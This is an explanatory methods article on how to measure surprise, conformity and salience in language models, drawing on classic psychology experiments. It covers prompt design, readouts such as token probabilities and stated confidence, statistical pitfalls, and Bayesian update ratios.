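# Measuring surprise, conformity and salience in language model behaviour

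## What surprise, conformity and salience mean in people and in models

Language models are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. Many researchers study them the way psychologists study people, by setting up a controlled situation, recording the response and describing it in psychologists' terms. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) proposed that name for the field. Three of the terms it borrows concern information that favours a different answer from the one a model would otherwise give. Surprise is the reaction to evidence that contradicts an expectation. Conformity is a shift toward an answer that others have given. Salience is the prominence of a piece of information, which can give it more influence than it deserves.

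One experiment shows why these words need care. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to four small open models. After a model answered, the next message showed it the answers of six invented peers, in lines such as "Mary: I go with (B)". When all six chose the same wrong option, 62.9% of the initially correct answers became wrong.

The models may have switched to B to conform, as a nervous student goes along with classmates. They may instead have treated six agreeing answers as evidence, which is often sensible. Or perhaps the letter B had become a likelier continuation of the text because it had just appeared six times. The recorded switch looks the same in all three cases. It is poor evidence for conformity in particular, since Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the peers from such prompts, kept the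 six wrong answers, and found that models still abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers.

### Constructs and operationalisations

A construct is a property, such as conformity, surprise or intelligence, that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. An operationalisation is a rule for measuring a construct as something researchers can count or compute.

Studies that measure conformity can define it differently. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) counts a model as conforming to a wrong majority whenever it answers a question correctly alone but incorrectly after other agents have given a wrong answer. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts it only when the model's answer matches the one the others gave. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a model correctly names Peterhouse as the oldest college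 in Cambridge, then switches to King's College after other participants give that answer. Had it switched to Trinity instead, only the first definition would have counted the change as conformity. The difference matters because, on two of their datasets, Zhu and colleagues found a significant number of answers that were neither correct nor the majority's.

Inferring a construct from behaviour requires a separate argument. Hagendorff and colleagues state it as a prediction that a model with construct X should show behaviour Y, and a model without it should show behaviour Z. Seeing Y supports X only if a control condition has ruled out other causes of Y. Failing to see Y does not prove that the model lacks X, since a model may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, just as people who can add sometimes get easy sums wrong.

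### Surprise

In people, surprise is the response to a violated expectation. Psychologists measure it in several ways, depending on who the subject is and what they can report.

Infants cannot report anything, so researchers time how long they look. In Karen Wynn's *Addition and Subtraction by Human Infants* (1992), five-month-olds saw a doll on a small stage. A screen then hid the doll, and a hand placed a second one behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two. Because they might have simply preferred looking at single dolls, Wynn showed other infants two dolls and a hand that took one away. These infants looked longer at two dolls than at one. How long infants looked at the same display depended on what they had reason to expect, which justifies calling their response surprise.

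In adults, researchers can use reaction time to measure surprise. In *An Experimental Analysis of Surprise* (1991), Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues had participants respond to a long run of displays that looked alike, then changed the appearance of one without warning. Participants responded more slowly on that trial. Adults can also rate how surprised they felt on a numerical scale.

These indices can disagree. A slow response may come from distraction, and a rating depends on how well people can report their own states. None of the indices shows whether the person then changed a belief, because someone can be startled by a result and still dismiss it.

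### Conformity

The classic measure of conformity comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who described it for general readers in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) and at length in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and matched a line on one card with one of three lines on another, calling out their answers in turn. All but one were confederates working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials, the confederates unanimously chose a line that was wrong by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard all but one of the confederates before he answered. The task was easy. The 37 control subjects, who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, made errors on fewer than 1% of the same judgements.

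A conformity rate means little unless its author says what it is a share of. Asch measured the majority's effect by counting each subject's errors on 12 critical trials. His 123 subjects averaged 4.41 errors, or 36.8% of critical answers. This is a share of answers, though readers easily mistake it for the share of people who conform. Asch reported that 29 subjects never erred, six erred every time, and the rest were spread across the range in between. The same counts can be reported as 76% of subjects following the majority at least once or as 95% defying it at least once. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described a review of 20 textbooks in which 16 gave the first kind of figure and none gave the second.

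The errors also had more than one cause. When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, some who had yielded said they had decided that they were wrong and the others right. Others said they had not wanted to spoil his results. Still others had taken their disagreement as a sign of some personal defect and tried to hide it. Asch was therefore wary of his own key term, "conformity". In his monograph, he treated it as a restatement of what happened that is mistaken for an explanation.

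Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished informational from normative influence, and researchers still use the distinction. Informational influence leads people to accept what another person conveys "as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads them to conform to another's positive expectations, meaning those whose fulfilment brings approval and solidarity. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. People say things they disbelieve to please their friends, and they accept facts from opponents whom they have no wish to please.

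To pull them apart, Deutsch and Gerard varied the social setting of Asch's task and kept the lines. Some subjects sat face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions, pressed a button to answer, and saw lamps that supposedly showed the choices of three other people. A third set had the same partitions and lamps, but the experimenters promised Broadway tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. With 24 critical judgements per subject, the average number of errors toward the majority was:

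| Setting | Mean errors |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a group reward | 12.47 |

Errors doubled when the group was offered a reward, even though the reward did not make the other players any better at judging length. It gave each subject a reason to care what the group expected of him. Seven of the 15 subjects in the reward condition spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the others, while none did in the anonymous condition without a reward.

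The 5.92 errors that remained under anonymity cannot all be attributed to informational influence, because Deutsch and Gerard learned from their questionnaires that many subjects had not realised they were anonymous. Still, there is a strong case for informational influence in Asch's task. Deutsch and Gerard point out that a person with closed eyes might safely stake his life on a unanimous judgement by several honest observers. The subject hesitates only because he also trusts his own eyes, and he sees something different. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique of how psychologists retell their classic studies, likewise notes that because the task is so artificial, informational influence and uncertainty about the task could play a part alongside the fear of disapproval.

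In another of their variations, subjects wrote down their own judgement before they learned the others', and average errors fell to between 1.4 and 2.5 in most versions. People conform less once they have recorded a first answer. Qu and colleagues, like many who test models, leave the first answer in the conversation when they ask again, so their models have a recorded answer, which Asch's subjects did not.

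### Salience

A salient cue is one that stands out. Psychologists are interested in cases where a judgement tracks a cue's prominence more closely than its diagnostic value, which is how well the cue separates the true answer from the false ones.

The best-known account is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Availability* (1973), which proposes that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard a list of 39 names and judged whether it held more men or more women. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. The famous names were easier to recall, and 80 of the 99 participants wrongly thought that the sex with those names was the larger group.

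Dale Griffin and Tversky took a different route in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They separated the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, meaning how much credence it deserves. Suppose that a spun coin favours one side and lands on it 60% of the time, and that heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of a heads bias by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between heads and tails matters:

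- 3 heads in 3 spins leave a difference of 3, odds of about 3.4 to 1, and a probability of 77%.
- 10 heads in 17 spins also leave a difference of 3, and hence the same 77%.
- 19 heads in 33 spins leave a difference of 5, odds of about 7.6 to 1, and a probability of 88%.

Participants were nevertheless more confident in small, lopsided samples than in large, balanced-looking ones that gave equally strong or stronger evidence. They responded to the proportion of heads and gave too little weight to the number of spins.

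The two experiments detect overweighting in different ways, which matters to anyone adapting them. In the list of names, fame varies while the count to be judged stays fixed, so any effect of fame is an error. The coin samples differ as evidence, so finding an error requires comparing the judgements with a calculation of how much evidence each sample provides. The strength of a sample also differs somewhat from prominence in the everyday sense, such as bold type or a place at the top of the page, although both can draw a judgement away from what the evidence supports.

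### Terms for language models

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it writes. It usually contains a system message with standing instructions, a user message, and any earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own. Where a sentence appears in the prompt can matter a good deal. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) inserted a short note naming a wrong option into questions that the model Qwen3.5-27B otherwise almost never missed. The note led to errors on 10.9% of these questions when it was in the system message and on 21.7% when it came after the answer options.

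Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called the token probability. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probability of each option letter at the point where the answer belongs. Hu and Qu do this and rescale the letters' probabilities so that they sum to one. If A has 0.45, B 0.27, C 0.12 and D 0.06, the total is 0.90, and A's rescaled probability is 0.45/0.90 = 0.50.

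Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects which token the program picks. The program raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, their probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at 2. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Hu and Qu use a temperature of 0 so that they can attribute a changed answer to the text they inserted rather than to chance.

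A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning is further training, on examples of requests and suitable responses, that makes it behave like an assistant. The two versions can differ in the property under study. Zhu and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four models and found that the tuned version conformed less in every pair, though the difference was small in two. A finding about "Llama" or "Qwen" is therefore incomplete without the version.

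Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, is text that a model produces before its answer. Some models write it by default in a separate thinking mode, and others write it when the prompt asks for it. Ni switched the thinking mode off and had the model explain itself in two to four sentences before giving the letter of its answer. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so these sentences help determine the answer. The probability of answer B immediately after the question is therefore a different measurement from its probability after a paragraph of reasoning.

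### What the human measures rely on and a model lacks

Several of the classic measures require a subject with a body. Hagendorff and colleagues give pupillometry, the measurement of pupil size, as an example of a method that does not transfer to language models for this reason. Looking time does not transfer either, because a text model receives its whole prompt at once and has no gaze to measure.

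Reaction time has no good counterpart either. A standard language model passes every token through the same fixed stack of computations, whether the token is expected or bizarre. Response time depends mostly on the reply's length, the hardware and the server load. Researchers could instead count the words of reasoning before an answer, but a prompt that asks for two to four sentences largely fixes that number. Ratings are the only human measure of surprise that carries over directly, because a model can produce a number on request. They are a weak measure, however, because Hagendorff and colleagues warn that models' self-reports are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Token probabilities can replace much of what is missing. They also give researchers an advantage, since no one can directly read how likely a person thought each possible answer was.

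Conformity tests on models lack the social consequences that people face when they dissent. Asch describes a subject who grows worried as the trials go on, pauses before he answers, and speaks in a low voice or smiles in embarrassment. He must disagree aloud, in front of people who have already committed themselves. Some of Asch's subjects were among friends whom they would meet again the next day. In a single chat, the six peers are lines of text that cannot react with disapproval to a dissenting answer. Unless the system stores memories between conversations, dissent also has no consequences for the model in later ones. The model may still produce the deferential replies that people write under such pressure, because it learned from a great deal of human text. We cannot tell from the rate of changed answers whether "normative influence" is the right name for this behaviour.

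## Designing the comparison and choosing what to record

Tests of surprise, conformity and salience in language models share the same design. The researcher gives a model two prompts that differ in one way, records its answers to both, and attributes any difference between the answers to that change. Most of the effort goes into ruling out other causes.

### The claim, the items and the prompts

Researchers should start by stating the claim they want to test, mentioning only what they can observe. For conformity, the claim might be "the model chooses option B more often when the prompt lists six participants who chose it". They can test this without settling why it happens, whereas "the model gives in to peer pressure" already includes an explanation. A claim about salience might be "the model follows a note more often when the note is in capitals", and one about surprise might be "the probability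 of the model's first answer falls more after a report that contradicts it than after an irrelevant one". Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, similarly recommends tying prompts to observable outputs and naming constructs cautiously.

The items should be questions that the model answers reliably when alone, just as Asch's control subjects almost never misjudged the lines. One correct answer is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a model gets a question right 80% of the time. If the researcher asks once, keeps the question because the answer was right, and asks again with peers in the prompt, the second answer will be wrong 20% of the time even if the peers have no effect. A safer method is to ask each candidate question about 20 times, with the options shuffled, and keep those whose accuracy meets a threshold set beforehand.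 The result then applies only to questions the model answers reliably. It probably understates the effect on other questions, because Hu and Qu found that models abandoned more of their correct answers where they had started out less sure.

The two prompts should differ only in the feature being studied. Comparing answers before and after a message from peers does not meet this requirement, because a second question can change answers by itself. When Hu and Qu only asked models to double-check, 10.3% of the initially correct answers became wrong. Six neutral lines, such as "Please review the question carefully", raised the figure to 19.7%. The control prompt therefore needs the same number of turns as the prompt with peers, and roughly the same length. If the researcher shuffles the options, both conditions should use the same set of orders.

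Changing one detail in a prompt can also change others that the prompt leaves unstated. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) cites earlier work by Gui and Toubia in which changing the price in a prompt also changed the sort of consumer information the model drew on. Similarly, replacing "six students" with "six experts" in a conformity test may suggest that the question is harder. Matched wording cannot rule this out, so researchers also have to state and vary the background they would otherwise leave out.

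### Four readouts

A readout is what the researcher records from the model.

Option probabilities are the rescaled probabilities of the option letters, taken from a single forward pass (one run of the prompt through the model). This readout takes the least compute because the model generates no text, and it has no sampling noise. It can also show that a prompt had an effect when the model's answer stays the same. For example, the peers' option might rise from 0.10 to 0.40 while the correct option falls from 0.85 to 0.55, so the model still answers correctly.

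The method works only if the answer starts with a predictable token. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, warns of surface-form competition, in which variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS" split the probability of one answer. Using option letters reduces the problem, but the researcher should still check the letters' total probability before rescaling. If it is only 0.05, because the model would most likely begin with "The", the rescaled figures describe a reply that the model would rarely give.

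Repeated sampling means running the same prompt many times in fresh conversations and counting the answers. It works on any model that returns text, and it can include the effect of written reasoning, but the estimates are noisy. If a model gives an answer half the time, the estimate from 100 trials has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such conditions has a standard error of about 7. Halving either error takes four times as many trials.

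A temperature of 0 removes the noise but hides most of the distribution. A rise in the probability of option B from 0.10 to 0.45 may leave the top answer unchanged, while a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 can change it. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes a related criticism of robustness benchmarks, which typically reduce the model's distribution to one greedy sample per wording.

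Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model gives when asked. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers collected it in a separate pass so the request could not influence the answer. They showed each model the question, the options and its own earlier choice, and asked it to pick one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

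Such ratings are easy to collect, but their absolute level is not very informative. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested its main models on a set of ten-option questions, which they answered correctly only 16–29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities. The ratings are also only moderately stable. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), two ratings of the same answer correlated at 0.63, so one predicts about 40% of the variance in the other. Comparing ratings between two prompts cancels a constant exaggeration, but a rating that is already at 95% has little room to rise.

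The remaining option, free text, is the only one that can show whether a reply mentions a contradiction or cites the peers. A second language model, called a judge model, usually scores the replies using a codebook of categories. Lin recommends refining the judge's instructions on replies that people have coded, then testing the final version on coded replies not used for refinement. Each category needs its own check. *Much Ado about Prompting*, which covers the scoring of messages from economics experiments, distinguishes intuitive categories, such as promises, from technical ones, such as levels of strategic reasoning, which a model is less likely to have seen in training.

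The judge's errors usually shrink the measured effect. If the judge mislabels 10% of replies in each direction, a true difference of 20 points between conditions appears as 16. Errors that differ between conditions are worse because they can create an effect where none exists. Removing the peers' answers from what the judge reads helps prevent this by hiding the condition.

| Readout | Cost per prompt | Works on closed models | Main weakness |
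|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | One forward pass | Only where the developer exposes them | Depends on answer format; usually taken before any reasoning |
| Repeated sampling | Tens or hundreds of replies | Yes | Sampling noise |
| Stated confidence | One short extra reply | Yes | Often far too high |
| Free text with a judge | A full reply, a judge's reading and human checks | Yes | Judge's errors |

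Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's interface, have been withdrawing the settings that researchers need. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* could still obtain token probabilities from GPT-4o. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, got neither token probabilities nor control over temperature from GPT-5.5. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature setting when the user turns reasoning off.

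Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore any temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenRouter adds that requests to Sonnet 5 still succeed when they include the setting, so a script that asks for a temperature of 0 will run without an error and return ordinary sampled answers. Sending one prompt 20 times before the experiment is a quick check, since answers that vary show that the setting had no effect or did not remove all randomness.

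### When the readouts disagree

Reading a model's probabilities and asking it a question can give different results. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly, or can quote the fragment and ask the model which word is likely to come next. Across four tasks and six models, the direct method nearly always scored best. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. A model that answers the question wrongly may therefore still assign the correct word a higher probability. The models were versions of Flan-T5 and GPT-3, none of them a chat model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

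Kraisingkorn and colleagues ran a newer test of what happens when a model writes before it answers. They work for a company that trains models to predict what shoppers will do, such as whether a customer will redeem a coupon. They read the model's probability of "YES" either immediately or after it had written two to four sentences of reasoning. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a customer who acted above one who did not, where guessing would score 50%.

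The immediate reading ranked customers better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, by as much as 14.5 points. The largest gaps were in models specially trained on shopping data. The one model without that training had differences of −2.2, +2.5 and +3.9 points on three tasks, which are too mixed to predict how an ordinary chat model would behave. But a few sentences of reasoning can change a probability substantially, even with the same model and facts.

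The token probability of an answer can also depend on the prompt that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held fixed each answer, its correctness and the confidence the model had stated for it, and measured the answer's token probability after two different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and its probability.

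The ranking of answers changed as well. Token probability ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. Stated confidence did so 70% of the time, so which measure looks better depends on the prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the better measure switched between prompts by more than sampling error could explain. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, so a researcher who measures probabilities should keep the instruction identical across conditions and measure at the point where the model would actually answer.

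The researcher should choose the primary readout to suit the claim. If the claim concerns what users of an assistant will see, the researcher should sample full replies with the assistant's usual settings, including its reasoning. If it concerns whether a piece of text changes the model's immediate preference among options, probabilities are more sensitive and take less compute. A second readout is a useful check, as long as the researcher names the primary one before seeing either result.

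### Why one wording is not enough

Brucks and Toubia asked GPT-4 which of two sets of items, such as countries, was closer to a third. They had filled the sets at random, so an unbiased responder would choose each about half the time. They wrote every question in 32 ways, using all combinations of five two-way choices: letters or symbols as labels, the order of the labels, the order of the sets, "closer" or "farther", and a request for an explanation or for none. When the sets were labelled A, B and C in that order and the question asked which was closer, GPT-4 chose B in 91.67% of cases.

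Rewording the prompt did not solve the problem. Replacing letters with symbols weakened the preference for particular labels but raised the share of answers that went to the first option from 53.55% to 73.35%. In a follow-up, telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference, and telling Llama 3.1 the same thing pushed it toward the second option. Taking the majority answer across all 32 wordings worked, bringing the choice of either set to 50% in both models.

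Paired prompts remove part of this bias. If a wording adds 10 points to option B both with and without peers, the difference between the two conditions is unaffected. But a wording can also change the effect itself, as the labels changed GPT-4's preference for the first option, and detecting this requires more than one pair of prompts.

These results come from older models, and newer evidence covers only small ones. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with at most 14 billion parameters. They assigned each model five personas and paraphrased each part of the prompt in five ways. In most models, changing the task instruction or the symbols labelling the answer options changed the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the question did. For many questions, meaningless changes to the prompt explained more of the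 variation in answers than differences between personas did.

A practical minimum is to balance the order and labels of the options and to write several versions of the instruction. The researcher computes the effect within each version and reports both the average and the spread. The spread also serves as a first test of the measure's reliability. Choosing one version after seeing the results would defeat the purpose. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh regard undisclosed choices of prompt, model and temperature as a form of analytic flexibility and propose running all defensible combinations. Their study of simulated survey respondents covered 2,592 combinations.

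### Why repeated trials are not independent evidence

Asking ten questions 100 times each gives 1,000 answers, but these are not 1,000 independent observations, because answers to the same question resemble one another. The repeats allow a precise estimate of how the model treats those ten questions but add little information about how it would treat other questions.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. With n trials in total, m trials per question and a correlation of ρ between trials on the same question, the effective number of observations is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Let ρ be 0.3:

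- 10 questions with 100 trials each give 1,000 / 30.7, or about 33 effective observations.
- 10 questions with 200 trials each still give about 33.
- 100 questions with 10 trials each give 1,000 / 3.7, or about 270.

Adding new questions is therefore far more useful than repeating existing ones. The same reasoning applies to the effect in a paired design, where the relevant variation is how much the response to the changed feature differs between questions.

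Pseudoreplication, the established term that Lin uses, is the mistake of treating dependent observations as independent. Mixed-effects models avoid it by estimating the variation between questions along with the effect. Brucks and Toubia let each triplet of sets have its own baseline for this reason. Hu and Qu pooled 6,860 trials per condition. They called the simple intervals around the resulting rates descriptive only, and tested their main contrast with a mixed-effects model. A simpler alternative is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole questions, with all their trials, and measures how much the result varies.

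### Fixing the effect size and the test

Before the main run, the researcher writes down the primary measure, the smallest effect that would matter, the test, and the number of questions, wordings and trials. Lin also asks for a stopping rule and a plan for multiple tests. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The plan should also cover how to handle unusable replies, which GPT-4 gave in 313 of Brucks and Toubia's 5,760 trials. If refusals are more common in one condition, dropping them can change the comparison.

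The smallest effect of interest largely determines how many observations the comparison needs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% requires about 200 independent observations per condition, while the same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% requires about 1,560.

### What zero conforming answers allow

Suppose a model never follows the peers in 160 trials. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would have zero width, implying that the model never conforms. The Wilson interval remains usable near 0% and 100%. When the count is zero, its upper end is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 160 trials, this is 3.84 / 163.84, or about 2.3%.

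A model that conformed 2.3% of the time would still give no conforming answers in 160 trials about once in 40 attempts. The data therefore support saying that the model rarely conforms, with an upper limit of 2.3%, but not that it never does. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 380 trials.

Both figures assume independent trials. If the 160 trials were 20 repeats of eight questions, and the model always answered a given question the same way, the effective number of trials would be eight. The upper limit would then be 3.84 / 11.84, or 32%.

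### Choosing the pushed answer from separate trials

A conformity test needs an answer for the other participants to give, and a natural choice is one the model does not favour. Suppose a model chooses each of two words half the time when the prompt mentions no other participants. The researcher runs 100 of these baseline trials, takes the word that came up less often, and runs 100 more trials in which the prompt lists participants who chose that word. The conformity shift is the change in how often the model chooses that word between the first set of trials and the second.

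The 100 baseline trials will rarely split exactly 50–50. On average, the count for each word is about 4 away from 50. The researcher always pushes the word chosen less often, so its baseline averages about 46%. A model that ignores the participants will choose that word about 50% of the time in the next 100 trials, because its low baseline count was due to chance. The researcher will then record a conformity shift of about 4 points even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

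This is regression to the mean, where a result selected for being extreme tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The bias is always toward conformity, so averaging over many questions doesn't cancel it and makes it look more certain. With 400 baseline trials, it falls to 2 points. It also shrinks when the model has a real preference, to a little over 2 points for a 55–45 split in 100 trials and almost nothing for 70–30. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) selects its pushed word this way. A bias of at most 4 points matters little for a shift of 40 but could account for all of a shift of 3.

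The remedy is to use one set of baseline trials to choose the word and a new set to estimate how often the model picks it when it answers alone. Where either word would do, the researcher can also choose by coin toss before collecting any data. Questions kept because the model answered them well need a fresh baseline too. Exact option probabilities avoid the problem because they have no sampling error. Hu and Qu could therefore push the model toward the wrong option it rated most likely and use the same probabilities as their baseline.

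## Measuring surprise at conflicting evidence

When a language model has settled on an answer and then reads evidence for a different one, such as a document, a test result or a remark, researchers can measure how improbable the evidence was, how far it should shift the model's belief, and what the model does next. Each of these is often a poor guide to the others. For example, a very improbable result can have no bearing on the answer, and a model can change its answer because of a result that should barely have shifted its belief.

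### Surprisal, Bayesian surprise and the response

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a piece of text in its context. For evidence E, the formula is:

surprisal = −log₂ P(E)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. An event with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit of surprisal, and each halving of the probability adds another bit.

How far the evidence should move a belief depends on Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form:

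posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The posterior odds are the odds that the hypothesis is true after the evidence arrives.

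Bayesian surprise is the size of that move. It is the divergence of the posterior probabilities from the prior ones, added up over all the hypotheses h:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | E) × log₂ [P(h | E) / P(h)]

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that a machine part is sound, and a test then reports a fault. The test reports faults in 20% of sound parts and 80% of faulty ones.

- The probability of a fault report is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so its surprisal is 1.94 bits.
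- The prior odds are 9 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The posterior odds are therefore 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69.
- Bayesian surprise is 0.69 × log₂(0.69/0.9) + 0.31 × log₂(0.31/0.1), or 0.24 bits.

Suppose the report also gives the part's serial number, which ends in 47. About one part in a hundred has that ending, whether it is sound or faulty. The ending has 6.64 bits of surprisal, far more than the fault report, but its likelihood ratio is 1 and its Bayesian surprise is zero.

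Neither number describes how the model responds to the fault report. The model may revise its belief, dismiss the report as an error, ask for a second test, or remark that the result is odd. These responses can occur together, but a researcher should code each one separately, because a model can remark on a contradiction and then ignore it, or revise its answer without explaining why.

After the report, a model that reasons perfectly still labels the part sound, because the probability that the part is sound is 0.69, which is above one half. The researcher therefore needs to measure the model's probability or confidence.

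### The update ratio

The update ratio compares the change in a model's belief with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Both are changes in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

update ratio = observed change in log-odds / log of the likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 means the model updated by the prescribed amount. Above 1 it overreacted, below 1 it underreacted, and a negative ratio means it moved in the wrong direction. In the example, the prior log-odds are 2.197 (using natural logarithms) and the prescribed change is −1.386.

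| Probability reported after the fault | Change in log-odds | Update ratio | Same comparison using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | −1.386 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | −2.603 | 1.88 | 2.41 |
| 0.85 | −0.463 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The last column divides the change in probability by the prescribed change in probability. Some researchers report this version, which gives different numbers from the log-odds version for the same behaviour. The advantage of log-odds is that the prescribed step for a given piece of evidence is the same from any prior.

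Weak evidence makes the update ratio unstable, because the prescribed change is close to zero. For a likelihood ratio of 1.05, the prescribed change in log-odds is 0.05, so an error of 0.1 in reading the model's log-odds shifts the update ratio by 2. If these ratios are averaged over many questions, the least informative ones dominate. Regressing observed changes on prescribed changes is safer, and the slope has the same interpretation. For irrelevant evidence, the prescribed change is zero, so the researcher should report the raw change.

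The readout has to track confidence in the same hypothesis before and after the model sees the evidence. If a model gives answer A with 90% confidence before the evidence and answer B with 90% confidence after it, the reported confidence is unchanged even though its confidence in A has fallen sharply.

### Surprisal as a description of processing

Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how long readers spend on a word, since people tend to slow down at improbable words. The usual objection is that surprisal is only a number computed from a probability distribution, and doesn't explain how a reader or a program arrived at that distribution or what happened when the improbable word appeared. A surprisal can be computed for every sentence even from a table of word counts, which nobody would describe as surprised.

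The objection is right about what surprisal can explain. Surprisal describes the event, but a researcher can still use it to test whether a response grows as the event becomes less probable. When studying a language model, the researcher can take the probabilities from the model itself, but for human readers they have to get them from another source.

A more practical difficulty is that a sentence's surprisal, which is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, includes the surprisal of its wording. Suppose the model gives a fault report a probability of 0.26, but would word it this way only one time in 16. The wording adds 4 bits, so the sentence has 5.94 bits of surprisal instead of 1.94. A rare spelling or a long sentence can therefore be mistaken for a surprising result.

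The researcher can correct for this by keeping the sentence fixed and varying the text before it, much as Wynn showed infants the same dolls after different events. For example, the researcher measures the surprisal of "The test reported a fault" after a description of a well-kept part and again after a description of a damaged one. If the context does not affect the choice of words, the wording adds the same 4 bits to both measurements and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

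### Reading the likelihoods from the model

Calculating an update ratio requires a likelihood ratio. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, get it from the models themselves. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author. The probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" at that point give the prior odds. The researchers then insert a sentence in which the speaker expresses a liking for social observers, and measure the two probabilities again to get the posterior odds. For the likelihood ratio, they measure how probable the inserted sentence is after each author's name.

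Their Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the log-likelihood ratio and the observed change in log-odds, over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and context. The coefficient rose with model size, from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to about 0.74 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 15-billion-parameter Qwen. Across all the models tested, it correlated at r = 0.906 with the log of the parameter count.

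A correlation ignores the size of the updates, so a model that always moved one-tenth of the prescribed distance would score a perfect 1. The slope of observed on expected changes is closer to an update ratio. It was below 1 in every model and ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 in the ten models for which Imran and colleagues list it. Even the best of those ten moved in the prescribed direction only 76% of the time. Larger models were more coherent, but they still updated less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied.

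Measurement error may explain some of this underreaction. The probability of a whole sentence depends on many details of phrasing, so the likelihood ratio is noisy. Because the ratio is on the horizontal axis, that noise flattens the regression line. The researchers found that the slope was lower where the evidence sentences were less probable, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

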